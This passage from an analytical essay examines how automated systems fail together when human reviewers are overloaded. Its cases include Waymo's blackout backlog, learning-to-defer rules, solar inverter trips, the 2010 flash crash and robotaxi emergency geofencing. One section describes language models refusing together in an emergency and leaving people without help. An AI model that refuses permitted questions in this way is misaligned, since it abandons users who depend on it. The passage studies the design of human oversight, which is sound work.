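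Waymo's hotline also backed up. Between about 3 and 8 pm, 911 dispatchers called it 31 times. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already overloaded, with about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, and Waymo's backlog took up more of their time. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stalled car blocked its way.

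The two accounts differ on when the trouble started. Waymo says about 5 pm, but city staff were dealing with a blocked road at 2:20 and calling the hotline from about 3. Both could be right, since a car can block a road when there is no backlog of requests. A minute-by-minute count of requests would settle this, but Waymo's filing doesn't include one. At a conference with regulators on 9 January, Waymo cited trade secrets and declined to say even how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo released the totals three weeks later.

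### What Koopman and Waymo made of it

Koopman, who blamed Waymo's management of its operations, also called the failure "entirely foreseeable" in a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive. The city's records support him. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response.

Waymo says it adopted the confirmation rule out of caution early in its operations. The rule worked in smaller outages, and the company was now adapting it to a larger fleet. *Saturation* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, describes the general problem of saturation, which happens when work arrives faster than a system with limited resources can handle it. Engineers easily overlook this risk because it appears only under heavy load. In this case, Waymo's engineers had created the risk by adding a check meant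 to improve safety.

Koopman and Waymo agree that the cars' driving was not the main problem, but they favour different remedies. Koopman wanted an earlier suspension, which would have limited the number of cars that could ask for help. Waymo instead now marks a region as blacked out so that each car there asks for confirmation less often. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which would give managers the prompt warning they need to suspend service early.

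An alert on dark traffic signals may not help in the next emergency. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there during a storm on 18 November 2026, but only after several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. An alert that covered every kind of request for human help would be more useful, though it would also give more false alarms.

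### A worked example of the queue

A simple model with illustrative figures shows how suddenly such a queue can fail. Its ratio of staff to cars is close to Waymo's. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. Outsiders can't check the other figures. When a US senator questioned seven companies, none disclosed how often its assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

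Suppose 800 cars share 20 reviewers, each of whom handles one request a minute. If each car makes one request an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute and the reviewers can answer 20. By the standard formula for randomly timed requests, about 94% of requests find a free reviewer immediately, and the average wait is under a second.

In a blackout, each moving car makes four requests an hour. With all 800 cars moving, 53 requests would arrive each minute, so a queue forms and the cars in it stop. A held car makes no new requests, which slows the arrivals. The system settles when the *m* cars still moving make requests exactly as fast as the reviewers can answer them:

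$$\frac{4m}{60} = 20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 300$$

The other 500 cars are held. At 20 answers a minute, a car waits 25 minutes on average. The table shows how this changes with fleet size, request rate and the number of reviewers.

| Cars | Requests per moving car per hour | Reviewers | Cars moving | Cars held | Average time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 20 | about 787 | about 13 | 1 minute |
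| 800 | 2 | 20 | 600 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 800 | 4 | 20 | 300 | 500 | 25 minutes |
| 800 | 4 | 40 | 600 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 1,600 | 4 | 20 | 300 | 1,300 | 65 minutes |

In the last row, doubling the fleet adds no moving cars, because the reviewers can keep only 300 moving. So a company whose fleet grows faster than its staff becomes more exposed to many requests for help at once. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put Waymo's fleet at 4,488 in November 2026, about 50% larger than in February. Waymo would need about 105 assistants on duty to keep February's ratio of assistants to cars.

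In the 800-car blackout, about 140 cars are held after five minutes and about 490 after 55 minutes. Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after requests surged. If each car went back to making one request an hour at that point, the queue would take another 48 minutes to clear. A similar lag may help explain why reports to the city peaked after the suspension, though the cars also had to cross dark traffic signals on their way back to the depots.

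Koopman's remedy and Waymo's both work in this model. The queue disappears if fewer than 300 cars stay on the road, or if each car makes fewer than 1.5 requests an hour.

Hospitals are worse off in one respect, because patients keep arriving however many are already waiting, whereas a held car sends no further requests. If the triage detector refers 100 patients a day once the new disease is widespread, and doctors have time to review 40, the backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 420 in a week.

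### Why staffing for ordinary days fails

Companies can manage with few reviewers because requests normally come at unrelated times. In the example, an average of 13.3 requests arrive each minute, with a standard deviation of about 3.7, so the reviewers' capacity of 20 a minute leaves a margin of 1.8 standard deviations. Busy and quiet minutes also cancel out over time. In an hour, the cars make about 800 requests, with a standard deviation of about 28, and the reviewers can answer 1,200.

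A larger fleet needs proportionally less spare capacity. With 8,000 cars, reviewers receive an average of 133 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 11.5, so the same margin requires a capacity of only 154. Spare capacity is then 16% of normal demand, down from 50%. This is efficient while requests are independent, but when one blackout reaches every car, demand rises by the same factor whatever the size of the fleet. A shared rise of 20% would overload the large fleet's reviewers but not the small one's. Years of prompt replies on ordinary days are therefore weak evidence that a company could cope with such an event.

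At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the company could increase the supply of remote assistance to match demand, KQED reported. In the example, that would mean going from 20 reviewers to at least 54 within minutes. Surfing Complexity points out that a company can't order more human operators the way it orders more computing power. Any reserve Waymo had in December was not enough to catch up in the 55 minutes before the suspension. The company said at the hearing that it had since improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

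### Deferral rules that account for workload

A fixed confidence threshold defers the same cases however busy the staff are. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) instead limit how many cases each expert can take in a given period, such as a day. One model estimates how likely an automatic decision is to be right, and another estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once to maximize correct decisions within those limits, giving more weight to more serious mistakes.

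Suppose a doctor has time for only one of two patients. For the first, the triage model has a 60% chance of being right and the doctor has a 90% chance. For the second, the model has a 55% chance and the doctor has a 60% chance. A rule based on confidence sends the doctor to the second patient, because the model's confidence is lower for him. The solver sends her to the first, where she improves the chance of a correct decision more, and the expected number of correct decisions rises from 1.2 to 1.45.

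Alves and colleagues tested the method on simulated bank account applications, reviewed by nine simulated fraud analysts. It cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. A manager can change the limits from day to day without retraining anything, which would help when staff are ill. The team also warns against training the model and the deferral rule together, as many other methods do. Such a model specialises in the cases it will keep, so if people become unavailable, it has to decide the cases meant for them, which it handles worst.

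Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, deal with a queue that carries over from one period to the next. They study social platforms, where software screens posts and sends a few to human reviewers. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts for each reviewer. Their rule sends a post of type *k* for review when

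$$w\, r_k\, \ell_k > Q_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the expected loss per period if the software makes its best guess, $\ell_k$ is the number of periods for which people will view the post, $Q_k$ is the number of similar posts already waiting, and *w* is a weight. The longer the queue, the more expected harm is needed to add a post to it. Fixed thresholds don't adjust to the queue, so they send reviewers too many posts when borderline posts are common and leave reviewers underused when such posts are rare.

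Lykouris and Weng prove that if software alone or people alone make all the decisions, the average loss above the benchmark can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in view. With their rule, it grows only with the square root of that time, so if posts stayed in view 100 times as long, the bound would be ten times as large instead of 100 times. The guarantee holds even if the number of reviewers and the mix of posts vary, so it covers part of what happens in a crisis. But it assumes that each type of post keeps the same pattern of harm, and posts recommending an old malaria drug might be harmless one month and dangerous the next.

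Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply similar reasoning to language models. Their system defers an answer when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of adding one more query to the queue:

$$c_e\,(1-h_j) > M(b)$$

Here $c_e$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, $h_j$ is the model's accuracy at confidence level *j*, and $M(b)$ is the penalty for a review plus the penalty for the extra waiting it causes when *b* queries are already in the queue. In the main experiments, the penalties were 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. One query arrived each round, and the experts finished about 35 reviews in 100 rounds. With these values, the formulas imply that even with an empty queue, the system should defer an answer only if its chance of being right is below about 69%. With five queries waiting,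 the cut-off is at most about 27%. The queue is full at eight queries, and the system then defers nothing.

The system learns from the experts' reviews how accurate it is at each confidence level, and treats a level as unreliable until it has evidence. Saketos and colleagues tested it with small language models on mathematics and medical exam questions. They measured confidence by asking each question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed. On the medical questions, even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models in the main tests were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A rule that treated this confidence as the true accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much excess loss, relative to a policy that knew the true accuracies, as the best learning method.

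That is good evidence for learning from reviews, but the method assumes that queries keep coming from the same source and that experts are always right. A shared shift can break both assumptions and also cut off the evidence that something has changed. Suppose answers at the highest confidence level are 90% accurate before an emergency and 50% accurate during it. Because 90% is above the cut-off, the system releases these answers without expert review, so their estimated accuracy stays at 90%. Sending a few random answers for review regardless of the queue would expose the drop, like the hospital's daily assessment of five coughing patients.

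All of these rules respond to overload by letting the software decide more cases. That is sensible if the model is still mostly right, because waiting also does harm. But in a crisis, it could let the model's worst decisions take effect without human review just when they are most common. Waymo's cars instead stopped by default until someone answered, which made them obstacles.

### When the reviewers go home

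A crisis can also reduce the number of reviewers. In March 2020 Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent many of their content moderators home because of COVID-19 and relied more on software. Some of the work involved private or disturbing material that moderators could not review from home. The companies warned users to expect more mistakes.

Short of reviewers, YouTube chose to remove too much rather than too little. By its own count, it took down about 11 million videos from April to June 2020, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Uploaders appealed about 3% of the removals, and YouTube restored roughly half of those videos. Facebook, which relied on people to judge posts about suicide and self-injury, was also short of reviewers. It reported acting on fewer of these posts, and harmful ones were missed as a result.

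The same thing can happen in the queue example even if nothing changes on the roads. If half of the 20 reviewers go home and each car still makes one request an hour, 200 cars end up held, with an average wait of 20 minutes. An earthquake could cut the staff and multiply the requests on the same day.

### Ways to shorten the queue

Waymo told the March hearing that it was creating a triage-type system to prioritise operational problems, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority. Triage can put the urgent cars first, though it doesn't reduce the number waiting. Suppose 5% of the requests in the blackout example come from cars blocking an emergency route. Answering those requests first takes one reviewer out of 20 and cuts those cars' wait from 25 minutes to about one, while the other cars wait about a minute longer. This is probably the easiest improvement available,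 but it depends on recognising the urgent cases. A hospital model that misclassifies a new disease as a cold would put the wrong patients at the back of the queue.

Another option is to assign cases in groups. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) compares this with assigning cases one at a time. The rule it uses scores each reviewer by expected accuracy minus a penalty that grows when that reviewer has had more than a fair share of the work. Grouping reduced errors modestly, and medium-sized groups did best, but every case had to wait for its group to fill. The method also assumes that each reviewer's long-run share of the work is fixed in advance.

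Grouping saves much more work when one answer covers the whole group. Suppose the cars in the blackout example face 200 dark intersections, and each time a reviewer confirms an intersection, the answer holds for 15 minutes for every car that reaches it. The reviewers then make about 13 decisions a minute, below their capacity of 20, and adding more cars does not increase that number. Waymo goes further by marking blackout regions, so that one decision covers a whole district.

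The drawback is that mistakes would spread too. With all 800 cars moving, each confirmation would cover about four of them, so a reviewer who overlooked a fallen power line would endanger four cars instead of one. A single wrong ruling for the whole city could endanger all 800. Intersections that look alike may also differ in important ways. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic at some of them, and a car with standing permission to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop still has to obey the officer. One of the Waymo recalls that Rivers reported was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

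AI reviewers would remove the shortage, since software could answer 53 requests a minute. But they would make the decisions safer only if they had information the first system lacked. A second model trained on the same past patients would probably approve most of the triage model's mistakes, and the doctors would no longer see the cases. Feng and colleagues' five guard models similarly rarely disagreed.

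A reviewer would be more useful if it had information that the deferring system lacks. An AI reviewer with the power company's outage map could confirm that a traffic signal was dark because of a blackout, and one with the day's laboratory results could spot a cluster of unusual infections. Human reviewers also need different information, since a remote assistant who sees only the car's cameras may have no more information about the wider outage than the car does.

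### Evidence that would settle the point

Waymo probably already has the most useful evidence in its records of the requests on 20 December. With the time of each request and reply and the number of assistants on duty, a team could simulate the evening under different policies, such as suspending service at the first surge, answering urgent requests first, or confirming each intersection once for all cars. For each policy, the team would estimate how long cars would have been held and how many would have crossed when they should have waited.

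If confirming each intersection once and sharing the answer among cars kept waits to a minute or two with almost no unsafe crossings, companies could prepare for a blackout without paying for a large reserve of staff. If conditions changed too quickly for a shared answer to stay valid, companies would have to choose between hiring many more people and taking cars off the road sooner.

A replay can't show how well people judge cases under a load they have never faced. To test this, a company could send its assistants simulated requests at four times the usual rate for an hour, without notice, and include some cases with known answers and an unfamiliar hazard. It would also give the same cases to an AI reviewer, which could take over much of the queue if it caught most of the first system's mistakes on the unfamiliar hazard, but would only shorten the wait, without improving safety, if it approved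 the same mistakes.

Social platforms could test the workload rules on their records from the first half of 2020. They would run Lykouris and Weng's rule and a fixed threshold on the same posts, using the number of moderators at work each day, then have people check a random sample of the decisions that software made alone. Comparing the errors before and after March would show whether a rule that adapts to the queue still helps when the posts themselves have changed.

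## When simultaneous shutdown or abstention causes the harm

A system that is unsure can stop or abstain instead of waiting for a person. Engineers usually treat that as the safe choice, and it is safe when only one system stops, because the others carry on. If a shared shift makes them all stop, their service disappears just when people need it. This has happened with solar plants and share traders and, less clearly, with robotaxis. In most of these cases a reduced service would have been better than none, although some shutdowns limited the damage.

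### A stop that is safe only for one system

Suppose a region has ten hospitals, each taking 20 ambulance patients a day. Each uses a model to forecast its free beds, and diverts its ambulances to the neighbours when the forecast is too uncertain. If one hospital diverts, the other nine get about two extra patients each, so testing the rule at a single hospital would reveal no problem. But if an epidemic makes all ten forecasts too uncertain at once, no hospital accepts the region's 200 daily ambulance patients.

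The error lies in the cost she assigned to stopping. A system should stop when

$$q\,H > S(f)$$

Here *q* is the chance that carrying on is a mistake, *H* is the harm if it is, and *S(f)* is the harm from stopping when a share *f* of similar systems have also stopped. A test of one system measures *S*(0). The right value of *f* is the share of the other systems expected to be stopped when this one is. If each of 1,000 systems is stopped 1% of the time, and the stoppages of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, that share is 0.01 + 0.99*ρ*.

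| Correlation | Average number stopped | Standard deviation | Share of the others stopped when one stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 11% |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 100% |

Each system has the same record in all three rows, so testing systems one at a time can't distinguish the first row from the last.

Stopping together can still be right, because a crisis also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose *H* is 100, *q* is 2% and *S*(0) is 1. On an ordinary day, stopping is right because *qH* is 2, which is more than 1. If many systems stop and *S* rises to 10, carrying on is better. But if the crisis has also raised *q* to 20%, *qH* is 20 and stopping is right again, even though it does ten times its usual harm.

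### Solar plants in the Blue Cut fire

The clearest example involves fixed limits in solar equipment rather than AI. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a 500,000-volt power line. Protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as intended, and the fault itself didn't disconnect any solar plants. Solar output still fell by 1,178 megawatts, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the grid's reliability standards.

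Inverters convert the panels' current into the grid's alternating current, which runs at 60 cycles per second (60 Hz). The inverters involved were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds if the frequency fell to 57 Hz. The short circuit distorted the voltage wave, and some inverters calculated a frequency below that limit, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. This false alarm removed about 700 megawatts for roughly five minutes. Other inverters correctly measured a voltage below 90% of normal and paused, removing another 450 megawatts or so, which took about two minutes to return in full. About 100 megawatts more tripped for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating.

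Disconnecting at the first sign of trouble once made sense. NERC traces many of the settings to a 2003 standard for generators under 10 megawatts on local lines. The standard reflected concern about islanding, in which a small generator keeps feeding a section of line cut off from the rest of the grid. Losing a few such generators has little effect on the grid. But by the time of the report, large solar plants had supplied as much as 47% of demand in California's main grid area on days of light load, and many of them still used the old settings. A newer standard for large plants listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz. Many manufacturers thought this required plants to disconnect, but NERC's task force wanted it to mean only that they could.

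As the main fix, the manufacturer agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency, over 100 times the length of the fault. The task force recommended that inverters that paused because of low voltage return to full output within five seconds. In its simulations, a single fault could expose about 7,200 megawatts of inverters to voltages below their cut-off, six times the loss in the fire. If those inverters stayed off too long, automatic grid protection would start cutting off customers.

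Removing the pause altogether is harder than changing a delay. One manufacturer told the task force that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement. Others had gone out of business, leaving nobody to rewrite the software. Regulation was also moving away from the pause, and National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages* cites a recent federal order on ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a disturbance.

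The problem continued after these first repairs. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, by NERC and its regional counterpart in the West, WECC, describes four more such losses between March and June 2024. In the largest, the grid lost 1,046 megawatts from 28 solar and wind units after a single fault. That was about as large as the 2016 loss, though it may represent some improvement because the grid had far more solar power by then.

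### The stock market on 6 May 2010

The crash of 6 May 2010 involved automated traders, most of which probably followed fixed rules rather than anything learned from data. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published their joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. On the afternoon of the crash, when markets were already unsettled, a fund began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price, so heavy trading made it sell faster. The futures price fell sharply.

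Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after an extreme price move. Each firm had good reason to pause, because the price might be a data error, or an exchange might later cancel one of a pair of trades and leave the firm with an unwanted position. Staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. Some firms returned with smaller orders or worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely.

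With so few buyers left, sell orders were matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be filled. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a cent. Prices had mostly recovered by 3 pm, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

The cause is less clear-cut here than in the fire, because the selling came first and would have pushed prices down even if every firm had kept trading. But the firms' own checks turned a steep fall into absurd prices. Each withdrawal also left fewer buyers, which made the next price move larger and more likely to trigger another firm's pause. The inverters in the fire reacted to one outside event within milliseconds, too fast for this kind of chain reaction.

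FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* describes one repair, a system called limit up/limit down, which restricts trading more narrowly than the simple pauses it replaced. If a share's price moves by more than a set percentage within five minutes, trading can continue, but only inside a band of prices. The restriction ends automatically when willing buyers or sellers reappear. The drawback is that someone who urgently needs to sell may be unable to do so at any price the rule allows.

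### Robotaxis on 4 July 2026

Of the three cases, only San Francisco's holiday gridlock clearly involved modern AI, and its causes are the least certain. More than 100,000 people came to the city for fireworks, and the Golden Gate Bridge was closed. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo's cars were stranded afterwards in or near the Presidio, a park with few ways out. Many people there reported losing phone service. Koopman pointed to the risk of lost communications and to a shortage of remote help, which he had also cited after the December blackout.

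A stopped car also blocks the ones behind it. In the December blackout, Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggested that staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. On a narrow road, cars can block each other this way even when their stops have no common cause. Suppose 20 cars are in line on a one-lane road and each has an independent 5% chance of stopping. There is a 64% chance that at least one will stop and block any cars behind it, however well they can drive.

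Stopping was not a stable condition either. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo confirmed, without giving a number, that some of its electric cars ran out of charge in the traffic and needed towing. One line of stalled cars blocked a connecting road in the Presidio. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that workers and local authorities needed several hours to clear the cars. A fallback that assumes help will arrive within ten minutes may become dangerous if help takes three hours.

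How much of the jam Waymo caused is unclear. Uber, which blamed its competitor, told city supervisors that two-thirds of its own human drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less by 9 pm. Barmann reports that Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". Waymo hasn't published how many of its cars stopped because of a safety rule, a lost connection, an empty battery or the car in front. Without those figures, the July gridlock is weak evidence about which rule stopped the cars, but it is still good evidence that a stopped fleet can make an emergency worse.

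Most of the fixes are still proposals. Waymo promised to learn from the night but named no specific change. In a letter covered in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie said there were reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. He asked the state for working overrides and for proof that the cars could handle large incidents. A member of Congress has proposed standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

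Mandelman is pressing for rules that could keep Waymo's cars off the streets altogether during major events. That would prevent the blockages, but it is also a simultaneous shutdown, which does more harm as more people come to depend on the cars. Walker Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that it could only be a short-term answer, because a hospital technician still has to get to work in an emergency.

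### When stopping is better

A confident mistake can do more harm than a stop. On one night in July, a Waymo car carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, and an empty one caught fire. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo had recalled the cars weeks earlier, after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites. A car that stops at a closed ramp may hold up traffic for an hour, but one that carries on could kill a road worker. Removing every stop to keep the fleet moving would therefore be a mistake.

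Even a joint stop can help. At the bottom of the 2010 crash, an automatic rule at the futures exchange halted trading in the falling contract for five seconds. The price was about 1,056 when trading resumed and rose nearly 4%, to 1,097, within three minutes, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. The timing is persuasive evidence that the halt helped, but CME was describing its own safeguard, and the price might have recovered anyway. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover.

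The futures pause differed from the firms' withdrawals in ways that probably matter. It had a fixed end, and it stopped sellers as well as buyers. Firms that withdrew one by one removed the buyers and left the sell orders in place, with no agreed time to return. (Broader trading halts, which officials or exchanges impose on everyone, are a form of emergency mode.)

In a smaller example from the fire, three solar plants totalling 400 megawatts stayed off until the next day, reportedly on the grid operator's orders. NERC notes that the three later losses that afternoon might have been larger if those plants had been running. When a fallback is likely to fail again, deliberately keeping some systems off can be safer than risking another sudden loss.

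### Designs that keep part of the service

Ride-through suits alarms that are often false and brief, but the system can make mistakes while it waits. Waiting five seconds does little harm in an inverter that can tolerate the disturbance, but a car at 30 miles per hour travels 67 metres in that time. A triage model that waited a day for confirmation would assess 200 patients in the meantime.

Reduced service is more widely useful. If the ten hospitals each kept accepting half of their ambulances when their models were unsure, 100 of the 200 patients would still have somewhere to go. A robotaxi could creep to the kerb instead of stopping in its lane, though it could only do so safely if it could tell where the kerb was. Walker Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition", the state a car reaches when it can't continue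 its trip, so that stopping in live traffic would not automatically qualify. But engineers have to build and test a second way of operating, which needs to work in the conditions the first couldn't handle.

Staggering is cheaper but easier to get wrong. Giving each trading firm a different threshold would not prevent a joint withdrawal in a falling market, because each withdrawal pushes the price towards the next firm's threshold. Staggering the return is safer. If 700 megawatts of inverters each waited a random time between two and seven minutes, they would come back at about 140 megawatts a minute instead of all at once, though some would stay off longer than they needed to.

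A reserve of systems built differently can cover for the ones that stop. When manufacturers replayed the recorded fault to their inverters, one model misread the frequency, so a mixture of models would have limited that part of the loss. But most installed inverters had the same voltage cut-off, and a mixture would have done little to reduce the loss it caused. Buying from several companies is no protection if all of them follow the same rule. Grid operators already hold enough reserve to cover their largest single loss, and they could count every plant with the same trip setting as a single plant. This would estimate the risk more accurately, but covering it would cost much more.

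The same reasoning applies to chatbots, although there seems to be no well-documented case yet of language models refusing together in an emergency. Suppose ten health services use the same model, and it declines questions about a new disease. Someone refused by one service gets the same refusal from the other nine. Switching to a similar model would probably bring the same result. If 100,000 people ask and a tenth of them then phone a helpline that can take 2,000 calls a day, 8,000 won't get through. A partial refusal would help, such as declining to suggest a drug but still listing the symptoms that call for an ambulance.

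### Evidence that would settle the point

The missing evidence for robotaxis is what caused each stop. Waymo could record whether each long stop on 4 July was caused by a safety rule, a lost connection, an empty battery or another vehicle in the way, then simulate the night with different fallbacks. If the simulation shows that letting cars creep to the kerb would have kept the Presidio's exits open without more collisions, regulators should require this kind of partial fallback. If most of the stranded cars were stuck behind other traffic, the fallback rule hardly mattered, and keeping some cars away from the event would have done more good.

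Grid engineers could make a cleaner comparison by measuring, after each new fault, the share of output lost by inverters with updated delays and by older ones that experienced the same voltage. If the updated inverters lost much less, that would mean that ride-through works and that the 2024 losses came mainly from equipment nobody had updated.

To test language models, a team could put 1,000 questions about an unfolding emergency to five models from different companies. If each model refused 10% of the questions independently of the others, all five would refuse the same question about once in 100,000, so the team would expect no such cases. Finding 50 would mean that a user refused by one model often couldn't get an answer from another. Doctors would then judge how many of those 50 questions should have been refused, and whether a partial answer would have been safe.

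## Emergency modes declared from outside

The inverters, trading programs and robotaxis that stopped together each acted on their own readings. In an emergency mode, someone outside declares the crisis, and every system that receives the message switches to prepared rules. San Francisco saw both approaches within a week in November 2026. Waymo paused its service on 18 November only after cars had got stuck in a storm. Four days later, Mayor Daniel Lurie announced that the company would pause again from the next day, ahead of heavy rain and very high tides, as St. Clair reported in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026). The second pause relied on a forecast, so no car had to get stuck first, but it still left people without the service.

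Declaring an emergency mode from outside works best when an emergency is sudden and local, and officials learn of it before the AI systems encounter it. It works badly in the first few minutes of an emergency and helps little when nobody has authority over the crisis.

### What a declaration adds

The strongest argument for declared modes is that they can cover the concept shifts that input monitors miss. No input monitor can flag the man with the cough, but an order to send every coughing patient to a nurse would still apply to him.

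An emergency declaration helps only if rules for using the model in an emergency are already in place. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and the US government declared a national emergency on 13 March. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts only in April, after nurses had complained. Apparently nobody had decided beforehand what the model should do in a declared epidemic.

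### California's two-minute rule

California's vehicle code, as published by FindLaw, lets emergency dispatchers, police officers and other first responders send a driverless-car company an "emergency geofencing message" directing its cars to leave or avoid a specified place. The sender sets how long the order lasts and can extend it. The company has two minutes to pass the direction to its fleet. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. A company whose cars break the restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

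The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and clearing the area can take longer. If a dispatcher closes a circle with a 1,000-foot radius, a car at the centre moving at 15 miles per hour gets out in about 45 seconds on a clear road. If 800 cars are spread evenly over San Francisco's 47 square miles, only about two are inside the circle, so even a mistaken order does little harm.

A blackout is harder to handle this way. The December 2025 blackout affected nearly a third of the city. If that area were roughly round, a car in the middle that was ordered to leave would have to cross about two miles of dark intersections, and might request help at several of them.

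How an order ends also matters. The draft regulations would have kept an area closed until the agency that closed it cleared it. SFMTA (2025), writing with the city's police and fire departments, objected that this would take up dispatchers' time. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the DMV then followed the law in having orders expire unless extended. Cars may therefore return to an active scene if a busy dispatcher forgets to extend the order.

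The rule was three days old when stalled Waymo cars added to the gridlock on 4 July. The law defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence". A fireworks display on a fixed date hardly fits that definition, though the traffic jam afterwards might have. For Fleet Week in October, city officials planned the limits in advance. They banned Waymo pickups and drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina and made much of the waterfront off-limits, according to Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* quotes transit officials as basing the restrictions on "lessons learned" in July.

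### Marking a blackout without stopping the cars

The blackout marking described in Waymo's January filing lets the cars keep driving under different assumptions.

A worked example shows why this cuts their requests for help. Suppose that on an ordinary day one traffic signal in 1,000 is dark. A car's camera recognises every dark signal, but glare also makes it report one lit signal in 1,000 as dark. By Bayes' rule, a report of a dark signal is then right only half the time:

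$$P(\text{dark}\mid\text{report}) = \frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.5$$

The car has good reason to ask for help. In a marked region where 90% of signals are dark, the same camera report of a dark signal is right more than 99.9% of the time, and the car can treat the intersection as a four-way stop without asking for help. The marking gives the car information it couldn't get from its own sensors, and the camera itself is no better.

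An outdated mark would be dangerous for the same reason. Once only 1% of signals are still dark, about 9% of reports are wrong, but a car that still assumes a blackout will almost never check.

### Texas without an emergency switch

Texas tightened its rules in 2026, mainly by requiring permits and emergency plans. Since 28 May, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, and the public can file safety complaints, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Companies must also give the state a plan that tells emergency crews how to reach support staff and move a vehicle. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the changes to robotaxis that had blocked first responders.

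The enforcement process is too slow to serve as an emergency mode. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, if the motor vehicle department finds a vehicle dangerous, it must give the company notice and a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company doesn't fix it, the department can issue a restriction. The restriction becomes final on the 11th day if nobody contests it, but can take about 20 days if the company asks for a review. The department can suspend an authorisation immediately only if the company fails to update or supply documents. Police keep their ordinary powers over traffic, but cities can't make their own rules for the vehicles.

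A mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, before the permit rule began, shows how voluntary arrangements can fail. City staff expected companies to keep cars about 1,000 feet from major emergency scenes. The Austin Chronicle reports that the first 911 call came at 1:58 am and that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance about eight minutes later. The area was closed late and was much smaller than expected. Firefighters spent several minutes trying to direct four or five other Waymo cars by hand before remote staff got the cars moving.

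An order like California's could have helped. If a dispatcher had sent one at 2:00, the company would have had until 2:02 to instruct its cars, about four minutes before the ambulance was blocked. City officials said the first blockage didn't affect patient care, so the case is better evidence of delay than of harm.

### Trading halts and manual overrides at banks

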